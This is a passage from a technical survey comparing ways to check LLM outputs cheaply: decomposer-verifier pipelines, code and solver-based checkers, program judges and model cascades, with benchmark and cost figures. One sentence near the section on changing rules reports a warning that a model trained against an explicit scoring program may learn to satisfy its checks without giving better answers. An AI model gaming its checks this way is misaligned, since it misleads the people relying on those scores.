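Some cheaper models worked well as decomposers. Nemotron scored highest at about a hundredth of GPT-5.5's price, although its lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Gemma was clearly worse than GPT-5.5, but Ministral, which is smaller than Gemma, scored only about 2 points below GPT-5.5. A model's size, price and score as a single-prompt judge were all poor predictors of its rank as a decomposer. The comparison with judge scores is a little unfair, though, because every model except GPT-5.5, Sol and Luna may have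 lacked the reasoning that a single-prompt judge needs on this task.

The low percentages exclude the cost of the hardware that runs Kev. Jev's checks cost about 7% as much as GPT-5.5 alone, so a pipeline with Nemotron and Jev would cost between 7% and 8% as much. The verifier would then be the main expense again, because it reads the paper repeatedly.

Changing the decomposer's instructions made a larger difference than most of these swaps. On the machine learning reviews, the NLP prompt gave an AUROC of 60.8. A stricter prompt, which allowed at most four premises and told GPT-5.5 to list only what the reviewer asserted or directly presupposed, gave 68.7. On the natural-science reviews, asking Jev whether the paper contradicted a premise gave 67.5, compared with 63.3 for asking whether the paper supported it. *PremiseCheck* had no development data for choosing between such variants, so the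 better figures may partly result from trying several versions on the same comments.

### Where the advantage ends

The pipeline loses its price advantage once a review is finished, because an editor can then send all the comments to GPT-5.5 in one call. The next table gives the NLP results for this setting. Costs are per comment, relative to checking one comment at a time with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning.

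| System | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone, medium reasoning | 64.9 | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, no reasoning | 67.8 | 7.7% |
| Pipeline, no reasoning | 69.0 | 20.2% |
| Both without reasoning, combined | 71.5 | 28.0% |

Without reasoning, the single prompt did no better than guessing when it judged comments separately, but when it saw them side by side it came close to the pipeline's score at well under half the cost. Seeing the comments together may help GPT-5.5 rank them, but *PremiseCheck* doesn't test why the score rose so much or why reasoning lowered it. The pipeline's lead of 1.2 points isn't statistically significant, and it depends on asking Jev 16 differently worded questions about each premise. With one question per premise, the pipeline scored 66.9.

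The two systems combined did better than either one alone. *PremiseCheck* ranked the comments by each system's score and averaged the ranks. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.56, so one system often ranked a faulty comment high when the other didn't. The gain over the single prompt was 3.7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The combination costs 28% of the reference price, slightly more than the pipeline did on single comments.

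The choice also depends on how many comments a person will read. *PremiseCheck* simulated an editor who reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper. Among papers with at least one faulty comment, the editor would find an error in 40% with the pipeline and 29% with the single prompt, when both checked all comments together. If the editor reads the most suspicious 5% of all comments, those flagged by the pipeline are faulty two to three times as often as randomly chosen ones, while GPT-5.5 alone did little better than random. Since 4.8% of all comments were faulty, roughly 10–14% of the pipeline's flags are correct. Two systems with similar AUROCs can therefore differ in how many errors they help an editor find, because AUROC measures the whole ranking and the editor reads only the top.

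The pipeline fell behind on errors of judgment. Checking a reviewer's premises doesn't catch these errors when the reviewer states only true facts about a paper but makes an unreasonable request or exaggerates a small problem. When the natural-science labels included such errors, GPT-5.5 alone scored 57.8 and the pipeline 53.5. The gap was much wider on machine learning reviews (81.5 against 59.9), but that set had only 16 errors.

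Most of the pipeline's false alarms on NLP reviews started with the large model, which does the decomposition. The three annotators traced 50 of these false alarms to the step that caused them. Decomposition caused 29 (58%), and verification and routing caused 7 each. Across all three fields, the most common fault in decomposition was adding a claim that the reviewer hadn't made, followed by referring to the wrong thing. For example, one comment apparently discussed a different paper, but GPT-5.5 changed "paper" to "the paper", which made the premises false, so Jev rejected them.

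A larger decomposer probably won't fix this, since GPT-5.5 did no better in this role than much cheaper models. The stricter prompt for machine learning reviews is more promising because it forbids the additions that caused many of the false alarms.

On natural-science reviews, verification caused 9 of 20 false alarms, more than any other cause. Jev can also make mistakes when a premise depends on where something appears in the paper. One machine learning reviewer wrote that the first section didn't cite CLIP, a well-known image model, and the authors agreed and added the citation. Jev gave the premise a probability of 0.04, probably because the paper cited CLIP in a later section.

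### When the last step has to weigh the evidence

LLM-ADAM checks G-code, the commands that a 3D printer follows, before the print starts. It assigns one of five labels: a good part, too little plastic, too much plastic, warping, or stringing (thin unwanted threads between parts of the print). One model extracts settings such as temperature and speed from the file. A second extracts the recommended ranges from the manuals for the printer and the material. Code compares the settings with these ranges. If the manual recommends 200–220 °C and the file sets 190 °C, the code records a deviation of 10 degrees, or half the width of the range. A third model, the judge, receives the table of deviations, the ranges, the settings and a shortened version of the file, and chooses the label.

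Eslaminia and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 mini as the extractor because it had read the most settings correctly (94%, against 91% and 93% for the other two models). They then tried three models in each of the other roles. The table shows accuracy on 40 files.

| Model that reads the manuals | GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
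| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Average | 72.5% | 82.5% | 85.8% |

Average accuracy varied by 13 points across judges (72.5% to 85.8%) but by less than 3 across the models that read the manuals (79.2% to 81.7%). With 40 files, each file changes accuracy by 2.5 points, so the ranking of Gemini and Claude as judges is uncertain. The weaker result for GPT-5.4 mini is more convincing because the model came last with all three sets of ranges.

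This shows that the choice of model deserves the most testing in the judge role. It doesn't show that the last step needs the largest model, because Eslaminia and colleagues chose three models in a similar price range, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from one of Google's cheaper lines, did slightly better than Sonnet.

The choice of judge mattered most for good files. The leading combinations recognised nearly every defect, but the best of them passed only 4 of the 8 good files. One combination, with GPT-5.4 mini reading the manuals and Sonnet judging, passed none, but its accuracy was still 80% because 32 of the 40 files were defective and it labelled them all correctly. In a workshop where 5% of files were defective, a system that flagged every defect and half of the good files would raise about 19 false alarms for every 2 defects it caught.

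On all 200 files, the version with Gemini in both roles reached 87.5%, compared with 59.5% for the best single prompt. This 28-point difference combines the effect of splitting the task with the effect of extra information, because the single prompt received only the shortened G-code and not the manuals. Eslaminia and colleagues attribute the difference to the split.

The two tasks leave different decisions to be made after the split. In *PremiseCheck*, the verifier often has to find a passage that settles one explicit statement, and a comment is faulty if any of its premises is false. LLM-ADAM can't use a similar rule because its test files deliberately include some with settings outside the recommended ranges that still printed well, and others in which one setting offsets another. Failing every file with a deviation would reject many good parts, so the judge has to weigh the deviations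 together.

*PremiseCheck* found the same divide when it tested models on separate tasks. Jev matched GPT-5.5 at checking and routing premises. But GPT-5.5 scored 71.3 and Jev 57.7 at judging whether a human reviewer had given sufficient evidence for a comment, which can't be done by looking up a single passage.

The savings also depend on which step uses the large model. In *PremiseCheck*, a cheap model does well at the step that reads the long document, so using the large model elsewhere cuts the cost. LLM-ADAM reads the manuals only once for each combination of printer and material, or four times for all 200 files, so even an expensive model would add little to the cost per file at that step. The judge runs on every file and accounts for most of the running cost. A cheaper model would save the most money there, but the judge is also the step where a poor choice of model does the most damage.

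## When can code replace the model's verdict?

A step that runs as code costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. LLM-ADAM already uses code for one step, comparing printer settings with the recommended ranges. Code can do more of a check than this, sometimes all of it, but only if a person or a model can write down in advance what counts as an error.

### Rules for what can be computed

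Suppose a shop tells its support model to answer in three bullet points and a polite tone, and the model returns four polite bullet points. Code can count bullets but can't judge politeness. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a checker called NSVIF that treats the two requirements differently:

1. A model lists the requirements and writes a formula for how they combine, here "three bullets AND polite".
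2. The model decides whether code can check each requirement. For the bullets, it writes a Python function that counts them. For the tone, it writes a short question for a language model.
3. Z3, a solver that works out whether logical formulas can all be true together, combines the answers. The bullet count fails and the tone passes, so the reply fails, and the explanation names the bullet count as the reason.

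A solver is useful for conditions such as "if you refuse a refund, give the reason", which a reply can meet either by not refusing or by giving a reason. It isn't needed for two requirements joined by "and".

Su and colleagues tested this on 820 pieces of writing, 429 of which broke their instructions. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1.

| Method | Faulty outputs caught (of 429) | Correct outputs flagged (of 391) | Accuracy |
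|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with two examples | 82 | 2 | 57.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning, tuned automatically | 388 | 173 | 73.8% |
| Three roles that debate | 312 | 60 | 78.4% |
| NSVIF, with a model checking every requirement | 348 | 49 | 84.1% |
| NSVIF, with code where possible | 406 | 18 | 95.0% |

The reported F1 is 94.8% for the full system and 69.1% for the plain single-prompt judge, but these scores treat a correct output as the thing to detect. With errors as the target, the full system scores about 95% and the single-prompt judge about 32%, because the single-prompt judge passed four-fifths of the faulty outputs. Replacing model checks with code added 11 points of accuracy. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

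The 41 remaining mistakes were 23 misses and 18 false alarms, and Su and colleagues traced none of them to code that miscounted. All 23 misses happened because GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checking code, and the changed version met the instruction. A developer can avoid this by having the program pass the original text directly to the checking code. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 came from questions that a model answered, such as those about tone.

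Sorting the requirements takes a capable model. GPT-4o mini put at least one requirement in the wrong category for 508 of the 820 items. For instance, it wrote code to check the topic of a text that only searched for a word such as "education". As a result, the pipeline flagged about three-quarters of the correct outputs. The plain judge with the same model flagged only 4% of them, but it caught just 16% of the faulty ones.

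The test favors code checks because every instruction in it contains at least one requirement that code can check. A shop whose replies mostly fail on substance would gain less from them. NSVIF also needs several model calls to write the checks for each new instruction, but a shop that gives its support model the same instruction every day could write the bullet counter once and reuse it.

Exact rules can miss errors even in dates and identifiers. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a checker for damage reports on medical devices. Before a model writes the report, logic rules check that the required inputs are present. In 100 test runs, they caught every missing input. Afterwards, code uses text patterns to extract the report's dates, numbers and identifiers and compares them with the source. It accepts 03.11.2024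 as the same date as 2024-11-03.

This comparison caught 83% of the invented values. It can only compare values that the patterns find, so its accuracy depends on how many formats the patterns cover. For free text, the system measures how similar each statement is to the source. This check caught 72% of invented statements but took 16.6 seconds per chapter. The input rules took less than 0.02 seconds. These percentages are detection rates and don't show how often the checks raised false alarms.

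### Programs that judge whole answers

A program judge replaces the model's verdict on the whole answer. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) introduced PAJAMA, in which GPT-4o writes its judging criteria as Python functions. Each function takes a question and an answer and returns a score. One might reward headings and words such as "therefore", while another measures how many words the answer shares with the question. Some functions call a small trained classifier, so they aren't purely code.

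GPT-4o wrote 52 programs for about 5 cents. Having it label the three test datasets directly would have cost $133 to $300 each. But the programs' labels were less accurate. A small model trained on them picked the better answer in 72.8% of new pairs from one dataset and 63.3% from another, against 82.9% and 74.5% for a model trained on an LLM's labels. On reasoning questions from RewardBench, training on the programs' labels instead of the LLM's lowered accuracy by 21 to 28 points. It raised accuracy on difficult chat answers for two of the three datasets (40.6% against 38.4%, and 57.4% against 48.7%), but of these four results, only 57.4% is better than the 50% expected from guessing.

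*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes a version in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 programs. Each program scores both answers from 0 to 1 and abstains if the scores are too close. The developers use 500 labelled pairs to set each program's threshold, discard programs that do worse than guessing and keep the best of the rest, fewer than 20 in all.

The remaining programs often disagree, and a plain majority vote would give a weak program as much influence as a strong one. PAJAMA therefore weights the votes by each program's estimated accuracy. It makes these estimates from how often the programs agree with each other, a method that doesn't need correct labels. In a simplified version with independent errors, a program with accuracy a gets the weight

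weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

Suppose a program that is right 80% of the time prefers answer A, and two programs that are right 65% and 60% of the time prefer B. A majority vote picks B. A weighted vote picks A, because the weights are 1.39 for A and 0.62 + 0.41 = 1.03 for B, which makes the probability that A is better 59%. In the 2025 version, weighting raised accuracy to 82.2% on one dataset, a 5.2% improvement on a majority vote. The method is weaker when the programs' errors are correlated. If most of the programs reward long answers, they will agree with each other and seem reliable.

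A probability of 59% is not much better than chance, so PAJAMA can send such pairs to a language model, along with those on which every program abstains. With most of the small models tested, accuracy was highest when 32–42% of the pairs went to the model. The combination of programs and OLMo 3 7B reached 82.2% accuracy and ran about twice as fast as using OLMo 3 7B for every pair.

Without a fallback, the programs averaged 78.1% accuracy on five datasets, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They were as accurate as OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters and 47 times as fast, but Qwen2.5 with only 3 billion parameters was about as accurate too.

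The savings are largest when there are many items to label. Labelling 20,000 pairs cost $7.21 with the programs, not counting the cost of the 500 labelled pairs, and $363.97 with GPT-4. A model trained on the programs' labels was right on 92.2% of new pairs from the same dataset, compared with 97.2% for one trained on GPT-4's labels. On RewardBench, the model trained on the programs' labels did slightly better, at 55.8% compared with 52.2%, but both results are close to guessing.

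Developers can also see why a program scores one answer above another and change the program. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove bonus points for bullets and numbered lists. After the edit, adding such formatting changed 13.7% of the verdicts, down from 23.1%. But the formatted answer won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%, so the edit made the verdicts more stable without removing the preference for formatting.

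PAJAMA judges which answer people prefer, but a refund reply can be well structured and relevant and still be wrong. Programs written from an explicit grading standard are closer to error detection. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) had models turn written criteria into scoring functions. Code can express conditions that a weighted list of criteria can't. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can switch to a separate set of checks that penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

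The best programs chose the better answer in 91% of pairs about the quality of arguments, 75% of pairs about helpfulness and 53% of pairs about health. GPT-5.5, judging directly, got 90%, 79% and 64%. On health, where errors matter most, the best program barely beat guessing. Each program score is the highest from nine variants, and a different variant did best in each category. The variant that got 91% on arguments got only 42% on health. The programs can also contain bugs, such as a function that declared a maximum score of 20 when its parts added up to only 19.

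### Programs for one topic at a time

Writing a separate program for each topic works better than writing a general one. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* on relevance labelling, the grading of how well each document answers a search query. Researchers need thousands of these grades to compare search engines.

For each query, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three programs. Each program checks whether a passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns these four yes-or-no results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program searches for the organisation's name and for a sentence about its founding that includes 1865 or 1878.

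The table compares the programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which grades up to 100 passages per request. The figures show agreement with trained human assessors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and this version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the last two columns, the programs' writer and Sonnet also received 16 human grades for each topic.

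| Collection | Programs | Sonnet | Programs, 16 grades | Sonnet, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Web passages 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Web passages 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web passages 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Web passages 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| News articles | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Covid research papers | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

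Agichtein and colleagues developed and adjusted the method on the first three collections, so the results there overstate how well the programs work. On the other four, programs written without human grades tied with Sonnet once and did worse three times. With 16 grades, the programs beat Sonnet on the 2022 passages, tied on the 2023 passages and did slightly worse on the two document collections. But the 16 examples covered every grade, so somebody had to know the grades before choosing them. Three examples from the top of an ordinary keyword search barely helped.

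Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and running them is almost free. The programs become cheaper than Sonnet after about 200 to 350 documents per topic, but most of the test topics had fewer documents than that. For the web passages, the programs without human grades cost $0.17 to $0.18 per topic, while Sonnet cost $0.05 to $0.09. A company that checks thousands of replies against one policy would pass the break-even point quickly.

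The programs fail most often when a passage gives the right answer in unexpected words. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage explained how heat and cold cross any part of a wall that isn't insulation. All three programs searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge" and gave the passage a 0, while the human assessor gave it a 2. Averaging the three scores didn't help because all the programs made the same mistake. On the 2019 and 2020 passages, programs written without human grades gave a 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that deserved the top grade.

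The programs did well on topics about a named person or thing, since a relevant passage has to contain the name. They did worse than a trained classifier when the answer was a number or a comparison, such as a singer's net worth or the difference between a hotel and a motel. Long documents with detailed relevance conditions were also harder, as the last two rows of the table show.

A strong model has to write the programs. When gpt-oss 120B wrote them, agreement on the 2021 passages fell from 0.65 to 0.34. A single program for all topics had an agreement of −0.09 on the same passages, slightly worse than chance. This design therefore calls an expensive model a few times per topic and no model afterwards, while a pipeline with a cheap verifier calls models for every output.

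### Translation into logic

A reply can also state every fact correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. A solver can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, if a model first translates both into formal logic. Suppose the policy says "Only items returned within 30 days qualify for a refund", and the order record shows that the kettle came back after 39 days. The support model concludes that the kettle doesn't qualify. The translation is:

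- Premise 1: Qualifies(x) → Within30(x)
- Premise 2: not Within30(kettle)
- Conclusion: not Qualifies(kettle)

The arrow means "if … then". The solver checks whether both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. In that case the kettle would qualify, so by premise 1 it must have come back within 30 days, which contradicts premise 2. The conclusion therefore follows from the premises.

Now suppose the translating model misreads "only" and writes premise 1 as Within30(x) → Qualifies(x), meaning that every item returned within 30 days qualifies. This rule leaves open whether late returns qualify, so the solver finds no contradiction and correctly reports that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises it was given. The check then flags a correct refusal because the translated rule isn't in the policy.

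This method is very accurate when the translation is easy. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to mark proofs written by language models. A model translates each step, and a solver called Prover9 checks that the step follows from the premises it cites and that the final conclusion follows from the premises the proof used. The verdicts agreed with human experts on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. LLM judges agreed on 77–87% of steps and 71–84% of proofs, even though they had a reference solution and the solver did not. But unlike a refund policy, the puzzles in *LogicGraph* began as logical formulas, which a model then turned into stories. The translator also received examples that paired such formulas with their wording.

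Ordinary reasoning is much harder to check this way. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) combined Z3 with a web-based fact-checker and ran both on 13 reasoning traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences. The combination found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. A single GPT-5 prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. The solver raised false alarms because people leave obvious assumptions unstated, and it flags any step that depends on one. The fact-checker added more by design, because it flagged every claim for which evidence was missing or conflicting. Chen and colleagues accepted this because they built the system to help people inspect a trace, not to give a final verdict.

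### Checking the translation

A second model asked to check a translation can also miss errors. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gave LLM judges long sentences with correct translations and with translations that contained a single error, such as a missing negation. The best judge, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but also half of the wrong ones. A larger, current frontier model would probably catch more errors.

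Some sentences also have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. A shop's policy that "all sale items are not refundable" could mean that no sale item is refundable or that some aren't. Clark and Katz cite an audit that found legitimate ambiguity in up to 48% of sentences.

*FOL-Proof* uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence. Z3 then tests whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of them. *FOL-Proof* abstains if it can't complete the analysis. In the strictest test, a separate logic program answered a question only if *FOL-Proof* had approved the translation of every sentence involved. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in three question sets. On the first set,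 unchecked translations gave correct answers to 76.5% of the questions and incorrect answers to about 13%.

Abstaining is acceptable if a person can handle those cases. But these question sets use simple, artificial sentences, and real policies would probably cause more abstentions. The grammar also accepts any possible reading, including ones people wouldn't normally intend.

### Translating only the policy

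A developer can reduce the risk by translating the policy once, testing the rules and leaving the documents in ordinary language. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, did this for confidentiality agreements. One of the company's rules flags an agreement that requires written confirmation of oral disclosures but allows more than 10 days for it. For each rule, a model writes true-or-false questions about the contract:

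- Does the clause cover oral disclosures?
- Does it require written confirmation?
- Is the deadline 10 days or less?

For a clause with a 30-day deadline, the language model answers yes, yes and no, and Z3 applies the rule and flags the clause. The model still has to compare 30 with 10. If it only extracted the number and code made the comparison, there would be one less chance of error.

The test used GPT-4.1, 95 guidelines and five contracts. *PolicyGuard* was right in 93.4% of cases and had an F1 of 73.7% for violations. A direct prompt was right in 75.8% of cases and had an F1 of 42.2%, which made it less accurate than marking every clause as compliant (86.5%). Over ten runs, *PolicyGuard* was right every time in 92.1% of cases, compared with 69.1% for a prompt containing the original policy.

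About half of the gain came from clearer rules. Adding the rewritten rule to the prompt, without a solver, raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% and made the prompt slightly longer. The separate questions and the solver presumably account for most of the remaining 9 points. With the rules in place, a small model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, beat the direct GPT-4.1 prompt, reaching 88.2% accuracy and an F1 of 61.6%.

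Malik and colleagues tested each rule on a passage that broke it and repaired the rule if it failed to flag the passage. This catches rules that are too lenient. A developer would also need compliant passages to find rules that are too strict.

Other systems use similar methods. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) combines language models with solvers for financial law, and *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) aims to improve the translation of questions and answers about policies into a formal language. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a separate checking function for each policy rule, including one that compares the target of a refund with the original payment method. That function would catch a refund to the wrong card, which the date check in the kettle example misses. *interwhen* can also use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs,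 to prove that the code matches a formal specification. But a model writes that specification from the policy, and the proof doesn't check whether the specification matches the policy.

### When the rules change

Once its inputs are exact, code can count the days between two dates or check whether a total adds up, a required field is present or a combination of conditions breaks a rule. It can't decide whether a tone is polite or whether "the lid doesn't close properly" describes a defect unless a model first turns the text into a yes or no. When a model gives the verdict, code can still restrict it, as in the certificate rule for overturning a majority answer.

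Even correct rules become wrong when the policy changes. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, code with the 30-day limit written into it will keep approving refunds on day 20, without any sign of a problem. A single-prompt judge that receives the current policy with every reply has the new limit in its prompt. Malik and colleagues note that companies often change their contract guidelines, which makes it impractical to collect labelled examples for each guideline.

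Rewriting the code cost less than 50 cents per topic in the relevance study, and rerunning it on old outputs costs almost nothing. Testing the new version is harder. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of using labelled errors to correct programs, and none improved agreement on new passages. Rules can also become less useful even when the policy stays the same. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained against an explicit scoring program may learn to satisfy its checks without giving better answers.

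The shop can make outdated rules easier to notice by keeping limits such as the 30 days in a settings file, storing the version of the policy that each rule came from, and stopping the check whenever the policy text no longer matches that version. It can also have a model or a person review a random sample of the replies that the code passes, because the code can't detect an error it has no rule for.

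## Does it pay to send only doubtful cases to a larger model?

A shop can use a cheap judge to check every reply and pass only the doubtful cases to a more expensive fallback judge. Developers call this a cascade. Each of the cheap judge's verdicts needs a confidence score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the fallback judges the case from the beginning, and its verdict replaces the first one.

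A decision model works well as the cheap first judge because it returns a probability with every answer. With an ordinary LLM judge, a developer can instead estimate doubt from how much several scores for the same answer vary. In Lail and Markham's test, however, using this variance to choose which cases to send to a larger model was no better than averaging the scores.

### The cost of a cascade

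The average cost of a case is

cost = cheap price + share passed on × fallback price

In the earlier example of a comment on a 10,000-token paper, one prompt costs 0.98 cents with GPT-5.4 mini and 3.3 cents with GPT-5.4. If mini sends 30% of the comments to GPT-5.4, the cascade costs an average of about 2.0 cents per comment, or 40% less than GPT-5.4 alone.

A cascade is cheaper than using the fallback alone only if the share of cases the cheap judge decides without the fallback is larger than its price divided by the fallback's. Here, mini must decide more than 30% of cases. Jev reads the paper once for 0.042 cents, so using it as the cheap judge would save money even if it decided only one comment in 50.

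Doubtful cases are often long, which makes the fallback more expensive than it would be if all cases were the same length. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which the larger model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one and receives 2% of requests. If all requests are equally long, the bill falls by a factor of 17. If that 2% are a hundred times as long as the rest, the bill falls by a factor of only 1.5.

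The break-even rule can also fail with three judges. In another example from the same paper, the judges cost 1, 2 and 100 per case, and the cheapest settles only 10% of cases. Under the rule, it would need to settle at least half to be worth running before the middle judge. But removing it raises the average cost per case from 12.8 to 22, because the middle judge can't settle the cases the cheapest one did and passes them to the most expensive judge.

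### The condition for a gain in accuracy

A cascade and its fallback give the same verdicts on every case the cheap judge passes on. They differ only on the cases it keeps:

gain over the fallback = share kept × (cheap judge's accuracy on kept cases − fallback's accuracy on the same cases)

Suppose a cheap judge keeps 700 of 1,000 cases, is right on 665 of them, and sends the rest to a fallback that would be right on 90% of all 1,000. The table compares independent errors with shared ones. In the second column, the cheap judge also makes every error that the fallback would make on the kept cases.

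| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge right on the 700 kept cases | 665 | 665 |
| Fallback right on the same 700 | 630 | 679 |
| Fallback right on the other 300 | 270 | 221 |
| Accuracy of the fallback alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 93.5% | 88.6% |

When the two judges' errors are independent, the cascade scores 3.5 points higher than the fallback alone. When they share errors, it scores 1.4 points lower, because the cheap judge is never right on a case it keeps if the fallback would be wrong. For the cascade to beat the cheap judge alone as well, the fallback must be right on cases that the cheap judge passes on and would get wrong.

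The fallback also receives harder cases than average. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a fallback that is right on all easy cases and 20% of hard ones, which makes it 60% accurate when there are equal numbers of each. If a cheap judge settles the easy half correctly, the cascade is still only 60% accurate, because the fallback gets only hard cases. A developer might expect 80% by assuming that the fallback stays 60% accurate on the cases it receives.

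Sending doubtful cases to a larger model works only if the confidence score separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A judge that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't be used to choose which cases to send. If the larger model is right 99% of the time, the cascade would have to send it 89% of cases to reach 98% accuracy. If it also costs 25 times as much per case, the cascade saves only 7% compared with sending every case to the larger model.

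### From FrugalGPT to a guarantee

Cascades of language models began as a way to answer questions cheaply. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built a system that learned which models to call for each query, when some models already cost up to 100 times as much as others. It matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, or improved on GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. According to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), later systems mostly changed the rule for passing a question on. AutoMix has a model verify its own answer, and agreement-based cascading checks whether several responses agree. The savings shrink when the small model often fails, because every failure adds a full call to the large one.

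Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied the idea to judges that choose the better of two answers, and added a statistical guarantee. The developer sets a target, such as agreeing with people on at least 85% of the pairs the cascade judges, and accepts a 10% risk of missing it. The method then works as follows:

1. People label a calibration set of about 500 pairs, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
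2. Starting from a very high threshold, a program counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it.
3. From that count, the program calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
4. It lowers the threshold until the bound would exceed 15%, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

If a judge's confidence is above a threshold on 200 pairs and it disagrees with people on 20 of them, the observed disagreement rate is 10% and the upper bound is about 13%, so the threshold passes. Each judge in the cascade has its own threshold. If even the strongest judge's confidence is too low, the cascade gives no verdict.

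The bound matters because the observed rate is often too optimistic. On a set of chat answers, a threshold for GPT-4 based on the observed rate met the 85% target in 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while the full method met it in 91%.

Jung and colleagues also needed a better confidence score, because the probability GPT-4 assigned to its verdicts overestimated how often they agreed with people's. They prompted the judge up to five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On one set of chat answers, this reduced GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points.

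The cascades started with Mistral 7B or another cheap model. The table shows the results on the chat answers. When GPT-4 judged every pair by itself, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

| Cascade | Target | Pairs judged | Cost (one GPT-4 verdict per pair = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4, one prompt per judge | 80% | 77.6% | 21.5% |
| Without GPT-4, one prompt per judge | 80% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
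| With GPT-4, one prompt per judge | 85% | 60.9% | 65.5% |
| With GPT-4, five prompts per judge | 85% | 63.2% | 285% |

The cascade saves a lot of money at the 80% target, but at 85% the one-prompt version costs about 8% more per pair judged than GPT-4 alone. The five-prompt version costs far more and judges slightly more pairs. The cascade also reaches higher agreement by leaving out difficult pairs. People disagreed more on the pairs it declined to judge, so many of those may have no clear answer. A shop would still need a person to check the replies its cascade did not judge.

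When errors are rare, even a judge that passes every reply can meet a guarantee of overall agreement. To detect errors, a developer would therefore need separate limits on false alarms and misses, with enough faulty replies in the calibration set to test the limit on misses.

### Decision models against LLM judges

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the widest test of whether a cheap judge and an LLM judge err on different cases. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 judgments. The judgments came from nine panels, which are samples of human-labeled texts from seven benchmarks. Every judge used the same written criteria, without examples or tuning.

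The table shows the share of labels each judge matched when the LLM judges assessed one criterion at a time. The last column shows how often a single human rater matched the average of the other raters.

| Panel | Jev | Decider | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (yes/no) | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
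| Health advice (yes/no) | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
| Learners' essays | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| Single chat turns | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Whole chats | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Assistant replies | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
| Long answers to questions | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
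| Chat replies based on a fact | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Chat replies based on a persona | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

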